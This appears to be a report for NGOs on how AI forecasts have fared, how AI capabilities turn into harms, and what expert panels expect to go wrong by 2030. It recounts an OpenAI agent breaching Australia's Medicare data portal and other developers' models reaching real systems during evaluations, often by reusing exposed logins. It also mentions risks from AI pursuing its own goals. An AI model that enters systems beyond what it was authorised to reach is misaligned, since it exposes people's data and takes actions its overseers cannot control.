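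The largest miss on record is the forecast of when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven in 2000, and people had solved only one. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054, according to Todd. In the previous round of the survey, in 2023, the estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so the forecast had moved a few years later, in the wrong direction.

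AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 21 months after the 2024 survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), which puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more. In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, found with the company's model Claude, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records.

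Forecasters who expected such a result earlier than the AI researchers were still mostly too slow.

- On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a question that opened in October 2024, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), with a median of December 2035.
- The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).
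- Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

The wording of these questions affects when they resolve. LEAP counted substantial help from AI, so the Navier–Stokes proof qualifies, and an expert who gave a 60% chance by 2040 was not simply wrong. Metaculus requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so its question could stay open long after the proof is finished. A question about the prize money would also still be open, since nobody has claimed it and OpenAI says it won't. An NGO that used either the Metaculus question or the prize money to judge what AI can do would have reacted late.

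Even allowing for these differences in wording, the median forecast of 2054 was too late. Todd says his own figure was low because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a genuinely new idea. Many mathematicians seem to have expected the same. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the October results "complete science fiction". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

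Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise and for its developers to measure because a computer can check a proof. LEAP's AGI question covers every non-physical occupation, and many of those have no such check, so it would be a mistake to move every long-range forecast forward by 28 years.

### Forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than almost anyone else expected. It describes one detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Two self-assessments have since compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's pace for each measurable prediction. A result of 100% means that progress is on schedule, and 50% means that it is taking twice as long.

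In February, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that overall AI progress was at about 65% of the pace its scenario had predicted. By August, its estimate was 70% to 90%. Some of that difference may come from the scoring. The February figure averaged the results by category, and a plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%. In August, the group also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was a clear miss. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best system scored 74.5%.

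Even so, this is a good result for a forecast that many people dismissed as hype. Some delay was to be expected, because the scenario was the writers' single most likely path and their median dates were later. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

The scenario was less accurate about how governments, companies and the public would react. It predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would be secure against criminal syndicates and its own insiders, but the group doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic is. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead at the end of 2025 was two months at most. The largest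 error was about how much the public would worry about AI, although the group now thinks it chose a poor survey question to measure this. The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, partly because its starting estimate was too high. A campaign group that planned around this scenario would have been roughly right about the technology but wrong about public opinion, which matters more for campaigning.

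Todd thinks company leaders have forecast better than their reputation suggests. By his reckoning, a reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, four had missed, including Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. However, the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and it marks a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true.

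Hit rates are hard to interpret. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, counts 33 full hits among the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025. Whether this 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, and the rate does not show whether the misses overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress.

### Are forecasters biased towards slowness?

This record could mean that forecasters consistently underestimate AI, and that anyone using their forecasts should move the dates earlier. The errors appear in both 2022 and 2025, among superforecasters, experts and the public. Todd's two mistakes explain how people could keep making them.

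The other reading is that the record contains much less evidence than it seems to. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament are a good example. If they were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be the product of the superforecasters' probabilities:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000

The four questions were not independent, because language models improved much faster than people expected and this raised the scores on all four tests. If they had been independent, a result like that would mean something was badly wrong with the forecasters' method. If the outcomes were instead as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the chance is 1 in 500 if the outcomes were independent and about 1 in 12 if they were closely linked in this way. The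 superforecasters were probably too pessimistic in 2022 on either assumption, but the experts could just have been unlucky.

Forecasts from other periods and groups do not show the same error. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges that on the whole they got it "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

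The best evidence against correcting all forecasts in the same direction comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, where the best score was 40.7%, and 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, where the best score was 1.13. The forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, at 88% against 80.9%, and too low on tests of hacking and computer use. Raising all of them would have made the accurate ones worse. However, the forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was far too low, at $16 billion against $30.4 billion.

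The forecasters were enthusiasts, mostly junior people working in or around AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this sooner were no better at forecasting 2025 than those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. By the following spring, she wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities again.

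The record therefore supports correcting particular forecasters on particular questions, rather than correcting all forecasts in the same way. Superforecasters and broad panels have underestimated how fast test scores would rise over the next year or two, especially when they forecast a slowdown that had not begun, as LEAP's experts did for eight-hour software tasks. On such questions, the measured trend is the better guide. Company leaders' forecasts need correcting in the other direction, towards slower progress. AGI has no agreed trend to extend, and nobody knows how much to correct a forecast for a date decades away. Forecasters also learn, so adjusting a forecast made in late 2026 for errors made in early 2025 may correct a problem that the forecaster has already fixed.

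### AI systems as forecasters

An NGO that wants its own forecast can now ask an AI system. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Specialised AI forecasters now do about as well on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election.

The claim that AI systems match superforecasters rests partly on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that includes questions generated from public data and others from prediction markets. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median, the first AI system to do so.

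The superforecasters last took part in 2024, however, so the institute must estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reasonably objects to this estimate, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different problem. On market questions, the forecasters receive the current market price, and by August none of the 527 on the leaderboard, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. An entrant could therefore score quite well by staying close to the price.

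Live contests partly avoid both problems, and their results point the same way. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question in Metaculus's summer tournament. The difference was far too small to be significant, and about a year earlier it had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in late August. He had argued a year before that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and has since worked with a company that makes AI forecasters.

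AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that this summer top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but he says that both have underestimated AI every year. He adds that some experts see no real problem with this record. Until someone settles that question, agreement between an AI forecaster and a human panel about AI progress should not make an NGO much more confident in either.

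AI systems are also weaker at conditional forecasts, which NGOs need to estimate how much harm a new law would prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago and found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

### Why the record is nearly silent on harm

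All the AI questions settled so far in the 2022 tournament are about progress. The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and how worried they were about catastrophe by 2100. An NGO therefore can't use short-run accuracy scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whose risk forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 3%. The first gives a 97% chance of three years without one, and the second gives 91%. If three years pass without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.06 to 1.

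The AI Digest survey addressed risk more directly by asking whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. These ratings concern capabilities, so even perfect forecasts of them would not have shown that the forecasters could predict attacks.

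The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Other questions cover deaths in public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

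## What turns an AI capability into a harm

Too few forecasts of harm have reached their target dates for an NGO to choose between them by track record. It can instead break a forecast into steps and ask which ones the forecaster is unsure about. For many of the harms that people fear could happen before 2030, the arrival of the AI capability is one of the less uncertain steps.

### Six steps from capability to harm

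Six things have to happen for criminals to use AI to break into a charity's computers and lock its records until it pays a ransom.

1. The capability exists: an AI system can break into a network like the charity's.
2. Someone has access to the system, with its safeguards off or weak enough to get round.
3. That person misuses it, or the system fails and does damage that nobody intended.
4. People are exposed, in this case because an attacker can reach the charity's network from the internet.
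5. The defences do not hold, perhaps because the charity has not installed a patch.
6. The response comes too late. Nobody notices the intruder in time, and the charity has no recent backup.

The probability of harm is the product of six probabilities, as long as each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(2 | 1) is the chance that someone has access if the capability exists. A capability forecast gives only P(1). Access depends on what companies release and at what price, and misuse depends on what criminals want. Exposure, defences and response depend on the victim. Two charities can therefore face very different risks from the same attacker.

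Forecasters can easily misuse this formula. A forecaster who splits one step into three and cautiously gives each part 80% has reduced the probability of the whole step from 80% to 51% without learning anything. The formula also covers only one route to the harm. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance of harm by at least one would be 26%.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. To keep the sums short, "use or failure" combines access with misuse or failure, and "defences fail" combines exposure, defences and response.

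| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability arrives by 2030 | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Use or failure, given the capability | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Defences fail, given use or failure | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Harm | 0.3% | 22.5% | 75 |

The high estimate of harm is 75 times the low one, and uncertainty about whether the capability will arrive accounts for a factor of only 1.5. If the NGO knew the capability would arrive, the estimates would still range from 0.5% to 25%, a factor of 50. If it instead knew the chance of use or failure, the high estimate would be 7.5 times the low one.

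This result depends on the ranges. Forecasters put the chance of some versions of AGI arriving by 2030 anywhere between 5% and 80%. For such a capability, uncertainty about its arrival would contribute a factor of 16 and be the largest source of doubt. The example fits capabilities that already exist or that most forecasters expect soon.

### Why a few high-risk cases drive the average

The lowest and highest products require every factor to be at its extreme. If each factor is equally likely to take its low or high value, independently of the others, there are eight equally likely combinations. Their products average 6.2%, but six of the eight are below 5%, and the median is 2.6%. About three-quarters of the average comes from the two combinations in which use is common and defences are weak.

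The products are lopsided because a single low factor makes the whole product small, and the other factors can't compensate, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. This effect is stronger in longer chains. On these figures, the NGO probably faces a low risk, but there is a smaller chance that the risk is serious.

For a decision about money, the relevant figure is the average risk, about 6.2%, rather than 2.6%. If the harm would cost a charity £1 million, its expected loss is about £62,000, not £26,000. The spread is useful for showing what is worth finding out. Learning whether defences fail 10% or 50% of the time would move the average to 2.1% or 10.3%. Learning whether the capability has a 60% or a 90% chance of arriving would move it only to 5.0% or 7.4%.

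This assumes that the factors are independent, and they probably are not. A country with many cybercriminals may also have poorly protected organisations. If heavy use always went with weak defences, and light use with strong ones, the average would rise from 6.2% to 9.6%. But a wave of attacks may also frighten people into improving their security. If heavy use always went with strong defences, the average would fall to 2.8%.

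The same problem affects anyone who combines experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives all six steps a 90% chance and another gives all six 10%. The pessimist's probability of harm is 53% and the optimist's is one in a million, so the average is about 27%, a figure neither expert believes. An analyst who picked one of their answers at random for each step would get 1.6% on average. The 27% is probably the better summary, because people who disagree about every step are likely to disagree about something that underlies them all, such as how competent governments and companies are. Picking at random would make sense if each expert were equally likely to be right about any step, regardless of which earlier steps they had got right.

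### Cyberattack: the capability and the recorded harm

AI models can already carry out cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, the Mythos preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run. This network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

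*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

But the test left out several later steps. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what a criminal could do with the public version. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence about capability, some evidence about defences, and no evidence about access or how quickly a real organisation would respond.

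Evidence of actual harm appeared later and is less clear. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on security and helps handle serious attacks. Its public statements this autumn changed within weeks.

- In late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.
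- On 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found, as Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports. The head of the NCSC nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months.
- On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

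The November statements are compatible because they measure different things. An attacker with an AI agent doesn't need a newly discovered flaw. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. AI-assisted attacks may also have risen faster than attacks as a whole, since some criminals will have switched to AI from other tools.

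Many of this autumn's attacks probably relied on models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC blamed the rise largely on widely available hacking software designed for security testers, combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. If so, the harm recorded so far is a poor guide to what criminals will do once cheap models reach Astra's level.

Cheap attacks are also a practical reason to doubt that the steps are independent. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale, but not to change their basic goals. Even with the same goals, criminals may well find a small charity worth attacking if it takes $50 of computing instead of a week of a skilled person's time. A better capability would then make criminals more likely to attempt misuse, and more likely to succeed when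 they do.

Organisations vary in how exposed they are to AI-powered attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects such attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and in *Cyber chief* it blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open to them. An NGO can't control what the next model will be capable of, but it can replace old software and test its backups, which should also help against attackers who don't use AI. Experts differ a great deal on how large the losses are likely to be.

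### The Medicare breach: harm from a developer's own system

An AI capability can cause harm without a criminal using it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

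Two of the steps differ when the system belongs to its developer. The developer always has access, often months before the public does and sometimes with safeguards switched off for testing. The harm may also come from a failure rather than from misuse. People can be at risk without having used AI or dealt with the company. The last step clearly went wrong in Australia, where the government could not respond to the breach because it hadn't heard about it.

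Other developers had similar failures over the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, as Martin reports in the September article. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Some of these intrusions therefore needed very little of the skill that the AI Security Institute tests for, and a forecast of advanced hacking ability would not have helped much in predicting them.

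The Medicare breach would fall far below a threshold of $100 billion in damage or 50 deaths. But a privacy organisation might reasonably set its threshold at any unauthorised entry to a health system, and the breach would then count as a risk that had materialised. Such an organisation would need forecasts that start before a model goes on sale.

### Biology: an early capability and a small annual probability

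A forecast can separate an AI capability from the harm it might cause. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if AI could match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems in a written test.

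Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it in April 2025, before the institute published the study. Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on tests, and this was one of the clearer cases.

Other biology tests had similar results. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), human experts scored 38.4% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and the best model scored 45.1%. On another test of troubleshooting, one of the stronger models scored 2.1 percentage points below the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer to testing misuse because it measures what people can do with AI's help. With that help, people with limited biology training performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks.

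Nobody can start an epidemic with a computer alone. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid being noticed. The experts had to judge how far good written advice makes up for a lack of laboratory experience, which a written test can't measure.

The annual risk did not necessarily become 1.5% on the day o3 passed the test, because many of the experts were picturing a world in the 2030s, with the other technology and defences it might have by then. If AI advice matters less without that technology, 1.5% is too high for today, but it may be too low if the defences they pictured do not exist yet.

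Even if the figure is right, such an epidemic remains unlikely in any one year. A 1.5% annual chance adds up to about 5.9% over the four years from 2027 to 2030, compared with 1.2% at the baseline. Most experts had expected to wait years for the capability, and it is now certain, but there is still roughly a 94% chance that no such epidemic will occur by the end of 2030.

The experts thought that measures at the later steps could remove most of the added risk. The median expert estimated that the annual risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models under strong safeguards and governments required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. That would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that the AI capability added. A biosecurity NGO that had scheduled its campaign for DNA screening around the date the experts forecast for the capability would have started at least five years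 late.

### The economy: disagreement about effects

Job loss is a different kind of harm because it can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. The uncertainty is about how employers, workers and governments will respond. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that people often treat as one: how fast AI will improve, and what a given level of AI would do to the American economy.

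A survey run between October 2025 and February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took about eight hours to complete. Participants forecast growth, employment and inequality with everything taken into account, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress to 2030, in scenarios like LEAP's. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

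The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Growth figures are averages over the five years before the date shown.

| Measure | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

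These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar levels before. Karger and colleagues estimate that in the rapid scenario, AI would account for about 10 million of the jobs lost by 2050, and ageing and other trends for the rest. The AI specialists expected faster growth than the economists did, but their forecast of 5.3% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario is far below the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

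To find out where the uncertainty came from, the researchers used a standard result about variance, which measures how spread out a set of possible outcomes is:

total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. The shares for economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 were as follows.

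| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI was therefore about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. Learning which scenario would happen would have reduced the standard deviation of the economists' growth forecasts only slightly on average, from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. If they had learned that progress would be rapid, it would have risen to 1.98, because they were much less sure about growth in that scenario.

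This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI and the economy mainly disagree about AI. But the 0.3% figure exaggerates the contrast. For this calculation, the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which would happen counted as disagreement about effects. When each economist's own uncertainty is included, the share due to AI progress is about 5%. Judging by the median forecasts for the two scenarios, separating them would raise that to perhaps 8% or 9%. Economists who agreed on the "rapid" scenario may also have imagined different AI systems, although their written explanations suggest that this was a small problem.

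The economists' low probability for rapid progress also reduced the share of doubt that came from AI progress. On the study's figures, giving the rapid scenario even odds would raise that share from 5% to about 8%. None of these corrections would make AI progress the main source of doubt. More seriously, the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn everyone's forecasts towards the past.

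Harm to workers is also hard to attribute to AI after it happens. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. An employment charity could see young clients losing work and not know whether AI was the cause.

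### How far slow adoption protects people

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the same argument about society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think this transformation will happen only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

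In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in some fields use lags decades behind invention, largely because people insist on safety. In terms of the six steps, an AI system may be able to do a task for years before many organisations let it.

Harms that come from widespread use of AI, such as mass unemployment, will probably lag behind the capability, because employers first have to buy the systems, reorganise the work and decide whom to dismiss. An NGO that supports office workers could watch this happening and might have several years to respond, though a company built around AI from the start could move faster than its older rivals.

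The argument is much weaker for accidents and misuse, which don't require wide adoption. A criminal gang can use an AI agent the week it becomes available, whether or not any bank or hospital has approved one. The Medicare breach required only one developer's agent. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience to AI's harms the most neglected defence.

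Slow adoption can even increase the danger, because the organisations defending against attacks may also be slow to adopt AI. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow faster than automated defences, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital that runs an agent on its own network could lose a great deal. The hospital therefore has good reason to adopt AI carefully, even though this gives attackers more time.

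An NGO therefore needs to ask who would have to adopt AI before a particular harm could reach it. Job losses among its clients would require thousands of employers to adopt AI, and surveys of businesses would give some warning. But one attacker using AI may be enough to steal its case records, and the NGO might not learn that the attacker had adopted AI until the attack.

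## What experts expect to go wrong by 2030 and how far they disagree

In two 2026 studies, AI experts estimated the chance of serious harm over roughly the next five years. One panel gave a single risk a 21.5% chance of becoming a catastrophe by late 2030. The other panel's answers imply only about a 15.5% chance that AI will cause any event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. The first estimate seems oddly high by comparison, because it covers only one kind of catastrophe while the second also includes smaller disasters. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as harm and how they combined the answers.

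### The Delphi study: 24 risks over five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the MIT survey that produced the higher figure. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. They answered from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert estimated the severity only of risks in their own field, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

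For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, infrastructure and the environment. The table shows three of those areas for the top three levels.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
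| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

An expert could therefore call an outcome catastrophic even if nobody died. The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some harms already cost more than that every year.

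The main estimates assume "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last column covers a second scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". That column's figure for false information comes from PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, and the rest come from Saeri and colleagues.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | With mitigations |
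|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 7% |

The order of the risks in this table means little because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05. These are also not the five risks most likely to become catastrophic. PPC Land reports 17% for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure, both higher than the figure for false information. The figure for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes is also about 17%.

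Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The 18 include the five in the table, as well as environmental harm, governance failure, AI pursuing its own goals, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient level for comparison, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below that level. The interval for false information already extends below 10%.

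They also point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. That is a fair reason for concern. However, the Delphi figures are averages of personal beliefs, mostly about things that have never happened, while dam engineers, who use such frameworks, can draw on long records of past failures.

#### Why the probabilities cannot be added up

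Many of the 24 risks overlap. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Other risks, such as competition, are causes of harm rather than harms themselves. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a developer released a badly tested model early to beat a rival, and someone used it in a cyberattack, the harm could count under competition as well as the other two headings.

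MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the figures into one. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks instead overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be 21.5%, the same as for the largest risk alone. The researchers did not ask experts for the overall figure.

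Readers also cannot work out the chance of a million deaths from the 21.5%, because an expert who expected $100 billion of losses and no deaths would have contributed to the same figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports it as odds of about one in five that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". An NGO that repeated the Axios version in a funding appeal would be claiming more than the experts did.

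#### How much mitigation would help

In the second scenario, organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The experts expected this to make all 24 risks less severe, but none fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power).

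The largest falls in percentage points were mostly among risks that started high. Experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, or the risks may only have had further to fall. Comparing proportional falls partly corrects for the different starting levels. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 58% for competition and by around 45% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, false information and AI pursuing its own goals. It fell by 39% for concentration of power and by only 29% for environmental harm. One expert explained the small fall for environmental harm by saying that large models and their data centres would keep consuming energy whatever happened.

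These falls are a poor guide to the return a funder could expect from a campaign. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigations short because they feared that experts would fix on any number they gave, such as a share of GDP. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another an international treaty. The researchers also did not ask which measures work or what they cost, so spending on a less severe risk with a cheap remedy could be a better use of an NGO's money than spending on anything in the table.

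#### No agreement on what matters most

All the experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of their lists. Concentration of power followed at 23.5%, then deliberate disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each appeared on 21.6%. Even weapons and cyberattacks appeared only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if every expert had picked three risks at random.

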